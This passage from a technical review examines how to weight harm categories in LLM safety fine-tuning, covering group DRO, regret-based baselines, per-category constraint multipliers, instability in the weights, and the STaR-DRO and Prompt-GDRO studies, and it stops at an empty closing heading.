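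In the standard DPO column, scarce categories tended to have higher harmful response rates, which supports the idea that some categories lag for lack of examples. But the match is loose. Child sexual abuse had the fewest examples and no harmful answers, while illegal activity had 26% of the prompts and a rate of 21.6%. Fixed weights that gave every category an equal share would take weight away from illegal activity even though the model still handles it badly. Adaptive weights could avoid this mistake if a high loss reliably indicated a high harmful response rate.

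Standard DPO is a reasonable but not especially strong baseline. It used the same data, learning rate and number of training steps as Staged-Competence (slightly more steps on one model), and every result averages three training runs. But Kumar and colleagues used the same settings for all methods instead of tuning each one, so some of the gain could come from settings that happen to suit Staged-Competence. The large gains also apply to teaching safety from scratch, because the models' built-in safety training had been deliberately removed. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on the original models, standard DPO's harmful response rates were already between 0% and 6.7%, and Staged-Competence lowered the highest rate to 3.8%.

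Over-refusal can't explain the result, since the models refused fewer than 2% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Their scores on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, fell slightly, by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

Simpler versions of the curriculum achieved part of the gain. Averaged over all models and test sets, the harmful response rate was 23.5% for standard DPO and 9.9% for Staged-Competence. Sorting the pairs from easy to hard, with no other change, lowered the rate by about 4 points. Gradually widening the pool from easy to hard pairs, with a single stage and a fixed reference model, lowered it by 9.7 points. This second version draws easy pairs more often than hard ones over the run, which is roughly the opposite of Group DRO, where the groups with the highest loss get more weight.

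Data quality may matter more than either approach. Kumar and colleagues combined two preference datasets and found that 82% of the preferred answers in one were unsafe, while 87% of the rejected answers in the other were safe. They kept only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. Standard DPO on this cleaned set brought Llama-3-8B's average harmful response rate down to 22%, compared with 72% on a different set that was about four times as large and that they describe as noisier. The 50-point difference is several times larger than the curriculum's effect on that model, though noise may not explain all of it because the two sets also have different prompts. Category weights don't protect against labeling errors and could amplify them if the lagging category has the most mislabeled pairs.

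Kumar and colleagues compared five methods, but did not include group DRO or DPO with equal category shares. Adding both would have been feasible. The 45 main runs took 450 to 600 hours on a single graphics processor, including evaluation, so the 18 runs needed for the two extra methods would have taken roughly 180 to 240 hours.

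## Is the category with the highest loss the one where the model is least safe?

Training on the worst category makes a model safer only if a high loss goes with harmful answers, and often it doesn't.

### Where loss and behaviour come apart

In supervised fine-tuning, part of the loss comes from the variety of good answers. A refusal to write malware can use nearly the same words every time. A reply to someone who mentions self-harm might open with sympathy, a question or a helpline number, and no model can predict which of these the training answer happens to use. On new examples from category $k$, the average loss per token splits into two parts:

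$$L_k(\theta) = H_k + D_k(\theta).$$

$H_k$ is the entropy of the safe answers, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect model. An entropy of 1.2 corresponds to choosing among about 3.3 equally likely tokens at every position. $D_k$ is the KL divergence between the safe answers and the model's predictions, and training can reduce only this part. Group DRO compares the sums $H_k + D_k$, so it treats a category with varied safe answers like one the model has learned badly.

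A low loss can also hide a serious failure. Suppose the safe answer is a 200-token refusal, and the model gives the first token a probability of only 5%. Once the refusal has begun, the remaining tokens are easy to predict, with a loss of 0.2 each. The average loss is then 0.214, barely above 0.2, even though the model rarely starts the refusal.

DPO's loss depends on how much probability the safe answer has gained relative to the harmful one, so it can fall while both become less likely. If training makes the safe answer 10 times less likely and the harmful answer 10,000 times less likely, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ drops from 0.69 to 0.41. The lost probability goes to other answers, some of which may be harmful.

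*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that as the DPO loss fell, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The paper does not divide its safety data by harm category, and for more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. In a simpler experiment that shows the mechanism, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". Pairs with a clearly harmful rejected answer may carry less risk, but *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also concludes from an analysis of the gradients that the DPO loss is poorly suited to learning refusal. It proposes separate training objectives for refusing and for unlearning harmful content.

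### How the choice of score changes the worst category

Take two categories with invented figures:

| Category | Loss | Lowest reachable loss | Excess loss | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Cybercrime | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 15% |

Self-harm has the highest raw loss, but the model is already close to the best it can do in that category and rarely gives a harmful answer. Cybercrime has the highest excess loss, which is the raw loss minus the lowest reachable loss. If the weights start equal, the step size is 0.5 and the losses stay the same for ten updates, group DRO puts 98% of the weight on self-harm when it uses raw loss and 73% on cybercrime when it uses excess loss.

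More training can't correct the first result. The self-harm loss never falls below 1.2, so the cybercrime loss could double from 0.6 to 1.2 without raising the worst-category objective.

### Excess loss and regret

The idea of minimizing the largest excess loss comes from Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, who call the excess loss "regret". Their objective is

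$$\min_\theta \max_k \big[L_k(\theta) - L_k^*\big], \qquad L_k^* = \min_{\theta'} L_k(\theta').$$

They illustrate the difference with two groups of numbers and a squared loss. The first group always gives 0.1, while the second is a coin flip between 0 and 1. The only available predictions are 0.3 and 0.6:

| Prediction | Loss, constant group | Loss, coin flip | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
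| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimizing worst-group loss gives 0.6, which lowers the loss on the coin flip by 0.03 and raises it on the constant group by 0.21. Most of the coin flip's loss is unavoidable. Minimizing regret gives 0.3.

Minimizing the largest regret can also lead to a bad choice, as a second example from Agarwal and Zhang shows. One model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90 on two groups, and another has losses of 0.51 and 0.40. The second model looks clearly better. A third model has losses of 0 and 1, so the lowest reachable losses are 0 on the first group and 0.40 on the second. The largest regret is 0.50 for the first model and 0.51 for the second, so minimizing the largest regret selects the first model over the second. The baseline of 0 is misleading because the only model that reaches it fails completely on the other group.

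Safety training could easily produce an unfairly low baseline. A model trained only on cybercrime refusals can reach a very low loss by refusing everything, but it would be useless to a developer who also wants it to answer programming questions. A fairer baseline would come from a model trained on both cybercrime refusals and harmless requests.

### Estimating the baseline

Since nobody knows the lowest reachable loss in advance, a developer has to estimate it. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a staged procedure that trains a separate model on each category, measures each model's loss on fresh examples from its category, and then runs group DRO with those losses subtracted. For $m$ categories and $T$ steps per stage, this takes $3mT$ examples, or $2mT$ without the separate measurement. With 12 categories and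 1,000 steps per stage, the full version uses 36,000 examples, three times as many as the group DRO stage alone.

Their second method trains the category models alongside the main one. At each step, it draws an example from every category and subtracts the category model's loss on that example from the main model's. The category models are poor baselines at first and improve as training continues. For convex losses between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that the overall error still shrinks at a rate of about $\sqrt{(\log m)/t}$ after $t$ steps. Language models don't meet the convexity condition, and training 12 extra models takes a lot of compute, although using small LoRA additions would reduce the amount. Oren and colleagues used an earlier version of the staged approach, in which they subtracted each topic's difficulty.

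Errors in the baseline build up because every weight update uses the same wrong number, whereas random noise in the batch losses partly cancels over a run. If one category's baseline is too low by 0.1 and the step size is 0.5, that category's weight relative to the others gains an extra factor of $e^{0.05}$ per update, which compounds to about 148 after 100 updates.

In the invented case, it takes only a moderate error to reverse the ranking. If the cybercrime model trains too briefly and reaches 0.45 instead of 0.2, the estimated excess is 0.15, and self-harm becomes the worst category again. Measuring the self-harm baseline on examples that its model has memorized has the same effect: a baseline of 0.7 gives an excess of 0.7. Small categories are the easiest to memorize, so their baselines need held-out examples most. Using an existing model as the reference is cheaper, but if it shares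 the main model's weakness in cybercrime, the excess loss there will be close to zero. (Mislabeled examples can raise the loss too, for reasons unrelated to how safely the model behaves.)

Subtracting a baseline helps less with DPO. If annotators agree on only 90% of a category's pairs, the lowest reachable loss is about 0.33, compared with 0.06 at 99% agreement, and it makes sense to correct for that difference. But when the labels are consistent, the lowest loss is close to zero, so excess loss is nearly the same as raw loss and subtracting the baseline does not address the problem of a safe answer becoming less likely.

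### Regret over errors in the reward

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) also uses regret, but for a different kind of uncertainty, since a learned reward model is sometimes wrong. For each prompt, the method considers every set of rewards within a fixed distance of the learned ones. Ordinary robust training maximizes the lowest reward the policy could get, while this method minimizes the policy's largest regret, which is the gap between its reward and that of the best policy under the same rewards.

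Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with learned rewards of 1 and 0.6, and the errors in those rewards can add up to 1. Ordinary robust training gives each response a probability of 50%, which ignores the reward model's ranking. The regret method gives the first response 70% and the second 30%. Wang and colleagues prove that, when the reward model ranks responses correctly, the regret method's true reward is at least as high as that of ordinary robust training.

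Wang and colleagues tested both methods on a model with half a billion parameters and measured the improvement in reward with a second, stronger reward model. Averaged over five seeds, the highest improvement during training was 1.43 for the regret method, 1.27 for Group Relative Policy Optimization and 0.79 for ordinary robust training. The two robust methods had the same information about likely reward errors, so comparing them is informative. The lead over Group Relative Policy Optimization is less certain, because Wang and colleagues also used the stronger reward model to set the error budget and tune their method, and a simpler version of the regret method reached only 1.17. These experiments support regret as a less pessimistic target, but none of them groups prompts by harm, so they don't show that regret would find the right harm category.

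### Weights from measured behaviour

A more direct approach is to replace the loss in the weight update with the measured harmful response rate $h_k$, as in the policy-gradient version of group DRO. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO don't generate answers during training, so the developer has to set aside prompts from each category, periodically generate answers to them, and have a judge mark the harmful ones. The model still trains on its usual loss. In the invented example, ten such updates would put 66% of the weight on cybercrime.

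*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* derives a related rule for weighting safety categories. Each category's weight is proportional to its share times the exponential of its score. The score is based on how often one model's answers beat another's, adjusted for how far both models have moved from a reference model, so it depends on answers the models actually produce.

Some evidence suggests that looking at the model's own answers helps, though it concerns individual examples, not categories. *DataRx* (2026) compared two ways of choosing 100 safety examples for fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct. One scored only the reference answer, while the other also considered the model's original response to the harmful prompt. Also considering the response reduced the attack success rate from 3.36% to 0.67% with one safety dataset and from 6.74% to 3.22% with another.

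Measuring the rate of harmful answers in each category requires a lot of generated text. With 12 categories, 200 prompts in each and 20 checks during training, the model must generate 48,000 answers and a judge must score them all. Even then, the measured rates are noisy. If the true rates in two categories are 5% and 8%, the difference between the measured rates has a standard error of 2.5 points, nearly as large as the difference itself. Judges also make mistakes. A judge that catches every harmful answer but also flags 3% of safe ones would turn a true rate of 2% into a measured rate of 4.9%. Reinforcement learning needs little extra computation for these measurements because training already generates and scores answers. The prompts used to set the category weights can't also serve as the final test, since training has adapted to them.

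Using measured harmful response rates to choose the category corrects that choice, but it doesn't correct the training signal within the category. If DPO on cybercrime pairs makes the safe answers less likely, a high harmful response rate will put more weight on those pairs, which may lead to more harmful answers.

### A limit for each category

Whatever the score, group DRO always pushes on the worst category, even when its harmful response rate is only 0.5%. A developer may instead want to set a limit $c_k$ for each category and otherwise train for helpfulness:

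$$\min_\theta L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_k(\theta) \le c_k \ \text{for every } k,$$

where $L$ is now the loss on everything the model should do well. The usual way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$ to each limit:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\theta) + \sum_k \lambda_k\big(h_k(\theta)-c_k\big).$$

The derivative with respect to $\lambda_k$ is $h_k - c_k$. A gradient step of size $\alpha$ that keeps the multiplier from going below zero is therefore

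$$\lambda_k^{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(h_k - c_k)\big).$$

The multiplier rises while the category exceeds its limit and falls once it complies. With a limit of 5% and $\alpha = 2$, the cybercrime multiplier might develop like this:

| Check | Harmful response rate | Multiplier after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.30 |
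| 5 | 3% | 0.26 |

Self-harm, at 2%, keeps a multiplier of zero throughout.

Group DRO is a special case of this scheme. Minimizing the largest loss is the same as minimizing a number $t$ subject to $L_k \le t$ for every category. Adding a multiplier $\lambda_k$ for each constraint gives the objective $t\,(1-\sum_k\lambda_k) + \sum_k \lambda_k L_k$, which has a finite minimum over $t$ only if the multipliers sum to one. These multipliers are the category weights in group DRO, and every category shares the same limit $t$, which training keeps lowering.

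With separate limits, the multipliers don't have to sum to one. Raising the multiplier for cybercrime doesn't automatically lower the one for fraud, and if every category meets its limit, all the multipliers can fall to zero. But the developer has to choose limits that the model can meet. If cybercrime can't get below 8%, a limit of 5% makes its multiplier grow indefinitely, so implementations usually cap it. The harmful response rate also has no direct gradient in supervised fine-tuning or DPO. In practice the multiplier would weight the category's training loss, which brings back the risk that lowering the loss doesn't change the behaviour.

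### One multiplier for all harms

Published methods mostly use a single limit. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) first train a model for helpfulness with DPO, then train on pairs that compare answers by harmfulness, using the first model to keep helpfulness in the objective. After each round, people judge a sample of the new model's answers as safe or unsafe. The algorithm converts these judgments into an average cost and uses it to update the multiplier by the rule above, up to a cap. In their experiments, a cost model replaces the human judges.

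Averaging over all harms brings back the original problem. If self-harm makes up 90% of the harmful prompts with a harmful response rate of 2%, and cybercrime makes up 10% with a rate of 15%, the overall rate is 3.3%. This meets a single limit of 5%, so the multiplier falls even though cybercrime is at three times the limit. Du and colleagues' costs can also be negative, so very safe answers in one category can offset harmful ones in another.

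### One margin or many

SafeDPO builds safety into the preference pairs. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, swap any pair in which the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, and discard pairs in which both are unsafe. When a pair has one safe and one unsafe answer, they also subtract a margin $\Delta$ inside the DPO loss:

$$\ell = -\log\sigma(\beta h - \Delta).$$

The same $\Delta$ applies to every kind of harm. Kim and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the optimal policy, and in their tests most of the safety gain came from the swapping. The share of safe answers was already high with $\Delta = 0$, and $\Delta = 50$ made the model less helpful. *BSO* (2026) therefore calls the margin a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective.

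A margin can keep a category contributing to training after its DPO loss has almost vanished, when raising the category's weight has little effect. The size of a pair's gradient is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta - \beta h)$, where $\Delta$ is the margin. Without a margin, a pair with $\beta h = 4$ has a factor of 0.018. Doubling its category's weight raises this only to 0.036, while a margin of 4 raises it to 0.5. Like category weights, margins act only on the difference between the answers, so they don't prevent the safe answer from losing probability.

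Cat-DPO applies this idea to named harm categories. Yang and colleagues give each category its own constraint in safety training, with a margin that tightens while the model still produces unsafe answers in that category and relaxes once the model improves. They tested the method on two language models against six other preference-learning methods, and report better overall helpfulness and harmlessness, less variation in safety between categories and a smaller gap between the best and worst ones. This is direct evidence that adapting to each harm category can help. The gap could also have shrunk because the best category got worse, but the better overall harmlessness makes that less likely.

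### Severity

The harmful response rate counts a rude joke and working malware as one failure each. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, shows how far frequency and severity can differ. Under adversarial prompts, illegal activities had the lowest average rate of unsafe answers among seven categories, at 18.27%, but the highest rate of violations that a user could readily act on, at 13.28%. A method that prioritized categories by their unsafe rate would have put illegal activities last.

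Developers can set stricter limits for more severe categories. If a harmful answer in category $k$ does damage $s_k$ and the developer accepts an average damage of $b$ per request, the limit is $c_k = b/s_k$. With $b = 0.1$, a category with severity 2 gets a limit of 5%, and one with severity 100 gets 0.1%. Strict limits take many prompts to verify. Even if a test finds no harmful answers, it takes about 3,000 prompts to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%.

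Severity also varies within a category, so a developer could grade each answer instead. Yuan and colleagues use a four-level scale, from negligible to high, that combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. The remaining unsafe answers from models trained on safe completions were less severe than those from models trained to refuse. This difference wouldn't appear in a harmful response rate.

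Grading answers by severity could reverse the ranking in the invented case again. Suppose a low-severity answer counts as 1 and a high-severity answer as 25. If all the harmful self-harm answers are high-severity and all the harmful cybercrime answers are low-severity, the average damage is 0.50 for self-harm and 0.15 for cybercrime. The result depends on the numbers assigned to each level, which no measurement can settle.

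### Pressure on harmless requests

Increasing a category's weight or multiplier can make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble that category. If every training prompt about hacking is harmful, the loss falls just as much when the model learns to refuse anything that mentions hacking as when it learns to recognize harmful intent. The increase strengthens whichever rule the model is learning. The model would probably first start refusing harmless questions close to that category, such as how to secure a home network, and an average over all harmless requests could hide this.

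Kim and colleagues show how steep the trade-off can be, though they apply the same pressure to all harms. They used XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that often sound harmful and 200 harmful ones. Safe RLHF adapts a single multiplier during reinforcement learning, and SACPO trains for helpfulness first and safety second.

| Method | Over-refusal | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
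| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO eliminated the remaining harmful answers but fully or partly refused 31 of the 250 harmless prompts, compared with 6 for SACPO. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strict objective, which rules out unsafe answers completely instead of limiting their average cost. The methods also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

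One remedy is to treat harmless prompts as a separate group. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) does this with separate rewards in reinforcement learning. The reward for answers to harmful prompts depends mainly on safety. For harmless prompts, the reward factors in the lowest of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores, so a safe but useless refusal can't score well. Only harmless prompts carry a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which leaves the model freer to change its answers to harmful ones.

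Adding a harmless group to group DRO would be riskier. Helpful answers are long and varied, so their raw loss may be the highest of all, and the harmless group could take most of the weight even if the model handles it well. Using excess loss or a limit on over-refusal avoids this. The loss on a single harmless group is also an average, so it could hide heavy over-refusal on one topic. Pairing each harm category with its own set of harmless look-alikes would reveal the problem, but would double the number of groups and leave fewer examples in each.

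When cybercrime requests and harmless security questions each have a limit, the cybercrime multiplier pushes the model toward refusing and the other multiplier pushes it toward answering. If the model can tell the two kinds of request apart, both multipliers can level off. If both keep rising, the model can't meet both limits with the data it has, and the developer has to add clearer examples, allow partial answers or relax one of the limits.

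## How unstable do the category weights become?

A category's weight changes at every update, often based on only a few examples. It can jump after one sample, stay high long after the model has improved on that category, or keep swinging up and down. The model then trains mostly on one kind of harm for a while and later mostly on another, so its final behavior depends partly on when training stops.

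### Batches that miss rare categories

If self-harm makes up 5% of the examples and training draws its batches at random, a batch of 32 has no self-harm example 19% of the time, and a batch of 8 has none 66% of the time. The simplest code then treats the missing category's loss as zero, so the self-harm weight stays the same while the other weights grow, and rescaling pushes it down.

In very small batches this can reverse the order of the categories. Multiplying a category's loss by its chance of appearing in a batch gives the average speed at which its weight grows before rescaling, apart from the step size. For batches of four:

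| Category | Loss | Chance of appearing | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.2 | 99.8% | 0.200 |
| Hate | 0.4 | 47.8% | 0.191 |
| Self-harm | 0.9 | 18.5% | 0.167 |

Fraud has the lowest loss, but its weight grows fastest. This is an extreme case of what Panaganti and colleagues call frequency bias. The code could reuse the last measured loss for a missing category, but that number may be out of date. When a rare category does appear, its average loss usually comes from one or two examples, so one odd answer can make the whole category look bad.

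### A correction that magnifies rare draws

GR-DPO counters frequency bias by dividing each loss by its category's training share $p_k$. Each draw then multiplies the category's weight, before rescaling, by $e^{\eta L_k/p_k}$. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1:

| Category | Share of examples | Loss | Multiplier per draw | Average growth per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 80% | 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.02 |
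| Hate | 15% | 0.4 | 1.31 | 0.04 |
| Self-harm | 5% | 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.09 |

The last column is the average change in the logarithm of the weight, and it now has the right order. But self-harm gets its growth in rare, large jumps. If the weights start equal and the losses stay the same, six draws might go like this:

| Draw | Fraud weight | Hate weight | Self-harm weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
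| Fraud | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Self-harm | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Fraud | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Hate | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Self-harm | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

It would take 72 fraud draws to cancel the effect of one self-harm draw on the ratio between the two weights.

GR-DPO applies the same correction to the gradient. After the third draw, it multiplies a self-harm pair's gradient by 0.75 × 20, or about 15. On the fourth draw, it multiplies the fraud pair's gradient by 0.13 × 1.25, or about 0.17. If the two gradients were the same size before scaling, the self-harm pair's would be about 90 times as large afterward.

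Luck matters a great deal here. The variance of the change in a category's log weight in one step is

$$\eta^2 L_k^2\left(\frac{1}{p_k}-1\right).$$

For self-harm, the change has a standard deviation of 0.39, more than four times its average of 0.09. For fraud, the standard deviation is 0.01, half the average. Over 20 steps, training draws one self-harm example on average. There is a 36% chance that it draws none, which leaves the unnormalized weight at 1, and an 8% chance that it draws three or more, which multiplies the weight by at least 221. Two runs that differ only in random seed could therefore train on very different mixes.

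GDRO-EXP3 draws categories according to their current weights instead of their training shares. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, chose this rule because it lowers the variance of the estimates. Once self-harm has a weight of 0.75, another self-harm draw multiplies it by only 1.13. The large jumps now occur in categories whose weights have fallen. If fraud's weight falls to 0.01, the next fraud draw multiplies it by 7.4. In their experiments, Soma and colleagues replaced the basic weight update with a more stable variant, EXP3P, because the results varied too much from run to run to compare methods reliably.

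### When the step size is too small

Lowering the step size shrinks the jumps, but it also slows the useful changes. A safety run with 10,000 examples, batches of 128 and three epochs has about 234 updates. The table assumes that every batch measures all three losses and that the losses stay at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 throughout:

| Step size | Final self-harm weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 |
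| 0.001 | 0.37 |
| 0.0001 | 0.34 |

With a step size of 0.001, the weight barely moves from its starting value of 0.33, so the method is in effect fixed rebalancing with equal shares and some extra code. Real losses usually fall during training and the gaps between them narrow, so even 0.01 could have little effect in a short run. A step size that works over 10,000 updates may have no effect over 234.

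### Old failures that keep their weight

Because the exponentiated-gradient update adds up past losses, a category with high early loss can keep a large weight for longer than a short safety run lasts. If the self-harm loss is 0.9 for 100 steps and then drops to 0.3, while the hate loss stays at 0.4 throughout, the weight on hate takes another 500 steps to catch up.

A moving average forgets much faster. It replaces the sum with

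$$S_k^{\text{new}} = (1-\rho)\,S_k^{\text{old}} + \rho L_k,$$

where $\rho$ sets how much the newest loss counts. With $\rho = 0.12$, the hate score would overtake the self-harm score after about 14 steps. This only helps if the weights depend directly on $S_k$. If the algorithm smooths the losses first and then adds them up as before, the weights are less noisy but just as slow to forget.

### Swings between categories

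The weights can also swing when there is no noise at all. Take a model with one parameter $w$, a fraud loss of $0.6+w$ and a self-harm loss of $0.6-w$. The best worst-case loss is 0.6, at $w=0$. Start at $w=0.5$ with equal weights, a step size of 0.5 for the weights and a learning rate of 0.2 for the model:

| Step | Fraud loss | Self-harm loss | Fraud weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
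| 5 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 21 | 1.11 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

By step 5 the model is almost exactly right, but the weight on fraud has reached 0.84, so training keeps lowering the fraud loss and raising the self-harm loss. By the time the weights have shifted to self-harm, its loss has passed 1.1. The cycle takes about 21 steps and never dies out.

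The category weights swing most when the losses are linear. Upward curvature in the losses damps the swings, and they are also small when two harm categories barely compete. Cycles are most likely when improving one category makes another worse, as with a harmful category and a group of harmless look-alikes.

### What the theory promises

The average of $w$ over those 21 steps is −0.01, which gives a worst-category loss of 0.61, compared with 1.11 for the last model. The convergence theorems for group DRO apply to the averaged model, but developers normally deploy the last one.

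For GDRO-EXP3 with convex losses, Soma and colleagues prove that the averaged model's worst-category loss exceeds the best possible value by an expected amount of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,(G^2D^2 + 2M^2 m\log m)}{T}}$$

after $T$ draws of one example each. Here $m$ is the number of categories, $M$ is the largest possible loss, $G$ limits how steep the loss can be, and $D$ is the width of the region the parameters may occupy. The bound grows roughly with $\sqrt{m}$, while the one that Sagawa and colleagues proved grows with $m$. A second algorithm removes the $\log m$ factor, and Soma and colleagues prove that no method can improve on its rate by more than a constant factor.

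The guarantee is still weak at the scale of safety fine-tuning. Even if the term for the model's parameters were zero, with 12 categories and losses between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would take about 12,000 draws, and a gap of at most 0.05 would take about 48,000.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, say that Soma and colleagues' analysis has a subtle flaw because it doesn't properly account for the weights' influence on later losses. Their own algorithm achieves a rate of $\sqrt{(m\log m)/T}$ with one example per step, both on average and with high probability. If each step instead uses one example from every category, the rate is $\sqrt{(\log m)/T}$. It then needs about the same total number of examples but roughly $m$ times fewer steps.

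They also give versions whose step sizes shrink over time, so the guarantee holds at every step, not only at a planned endpoint. This is useful when a developer might stop early, though the guarantee again applies only to an averaged model.

A developer could follow the theory by averaging the parameters of several late checkpoints, ideally over at least one full cycle of the category weights. This is easy to try, but it isn't guaranteed to work for a neural network, so the averaged model needs its own safety test.

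### STaR-DRO: clinical messages

*STaR-DRO* (April 2026) shows how these problems can arise in a language model. Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues fine-tuned models to label messages between patients and clinicians using nine communication codes, such as giving information or sharing a decision, and to quote the supporting text. The codes served as the groups. The most common had 930 labeled passages and the rarest had 26. This is not a safety experiment, but the training set was small (1,268 sentences) and very uneven, as safety data often is. The batches held only three sentences per device, so most batches can have covered only a few of the nine codes.

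The table gives the F1 score for the codes, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Llama model | Plain fine-tuning | Standard group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 77.86 | 75.91 | 77.78 |
| 3B | 78.85 | 76.74 | 79.98 |
| 8B | 78.61 | 76.94 | 79.77 |
| 70B | 79.24 | 80.02 | 81.47 |

Standard group DRO lowered the score by an average of 1.91 points on the three smaller models and raised it by 0.78 on the largest. STaR-DRO reversed the losses at 3B and 8B. At 1B it only matched plain fine-tuning, although the paper describes an improvement on all four models. The table has no error bars, but three drops of similar size are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

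Fodeh and colleagues attribute the drop in F1 score to noisy batches and to weight wasted on easy groups. The drop doesn't prove that the weights were unstable, though. On the 3B model, standard group DRO lowered the average loss over the groups from 0.328 to 0.301 while the F1 score fell by 2.11 points, so part of the problem may be that a lower loss didn't reliably mean more accurate labels.

STaR-DRO makes three main changes. It smooths each group's loss with a moving average and divides it by the average for the current batch. It replaces the exponential update with one that can set weights to exactly zero. And it turns each weight $q_k$ into a capped multiplier on the loss,

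$$m_k = 1 + (U-1)\left(\frac{\max(Kq_k - 1,\,0)}{K-1}\right)^{0.75},$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and $U$ is the cap. With nine groups and a cap of 15, a group with an equal share of the weight gets a multiplier of 1, and one with a weight of 0.245 gets 4.4. No group gets less than 1. However, the method divides each batch's loss by the sum of the multipliers, so raising one group still reduces the others' share of that batch.

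Removing the parts one at a time on the 3B model gave these changes in code F1 relative to plain fine-tuning:

| Version | Change in F1 | Average group loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full STaR-DRO | +1.13 | 0.293 |
| Without batch scaling | +0.27 | 0.319 |
| Without the moving average | +0.07 | 0.310 |
| Without capped multipliers | −0.55 | 0.310 |
| Standard group DRO | −2.11 | 0.301 |

The capped multipliers mattered most for F1. The comparison doesn't include a version without the sparse update, so the update's contribution is unknown. It may be small, because every group kept a noticeable weight in the recommended setting.

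In the same setting, it is unclear whether the weights tracked group frequency or loss. The two largest weights, about 0.245 each, went to the two most common codes, which make up more than 65% of the labels. This could be frequency bias, because STaR-DRO gives a signal of zero to any group missing from a batch. But the common groups also had a higher average loss than the rare ones under plain fine-tuning (0.358 against 0.313), so the weights may have followed the loss.

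Fodeh and colleagues also show that the weights are sensitive to the settings. Two groups took over 94% of the weight and another dropped to zero under more aggressive settings, while all nine weights stayed between 0.093 and 0.113 under milder ones. When the weights in STaR-DRO are nearly equal, the multipliers are close to 1, so training returns to minimizing the average loss rather than giving each category an equal share.

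### Prompt-GDRO: mathematics problems

Prompt-GDRO, from January 2026, handles groups whose members change during training. Panaganti and colleagues sort mathematics prompts into ten groups by how often the model has recently solved them in at least one of eight attempts. Noise could make a prompt near a boundary switch groups repeatedly, so a prompt moves only when its success rate crosses the boundary by a set margin. Harm categories don't need this margin because a prompt about fraud stays in the fraud category throughout training.

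The weights are exponentials of a moving average of each group's loss, with $\rho = 0.12$, so old failures fade. The multiplier on a prompt's advantages can't exceed 15. The table shows the share of test problems solved in at least one of eight attempts:

| Qwen3 model | Group Relative Policy Optimization | Prompt-GDRO | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 4.9 | 9.7% |
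| 4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 7.4 | 13.1% |
| 8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 5.6 | 9.0% |

There is no steady trend with model size. These results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show how good the last model is when performance fluctuates, which is what matters here. They also aren't safety results, and the scores are averages over benchmarks, not worst-group scores.

A smaller test on the MATH benchmark does report the worst group's accuracy on a single attempt, which was 33.9% for ordinary training, 37.7% for a version of group DRO with fixed classes, and 39.6% for the smoothed method. The unsmoothed weights collapsed onto about 12 groups, while the smoothed ones stayed spread over about 24. This is the most direct evidence that smoothing steadies the weights and helps the worst group, although smoothing accounts for only 1.9 points of the 5.7-point gain over ordinary training.

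The score behind the weights may not measure difficulty. The paper defines it as the average training loss over all responses to a prompt. Until the model moves away from the version that generated the responses, the advantages in that average sum to zero, and the score is mainly a small penalty for distance from the original model. Early in training, the weights also tended to be higher for prompts that the model solved more often than the typical prompt. That may well help learning, because prompts with no correct response give no signal. But a safety developer who wants to train on the worst category should check that the weights emphasize that category.

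### Comparing the remedies

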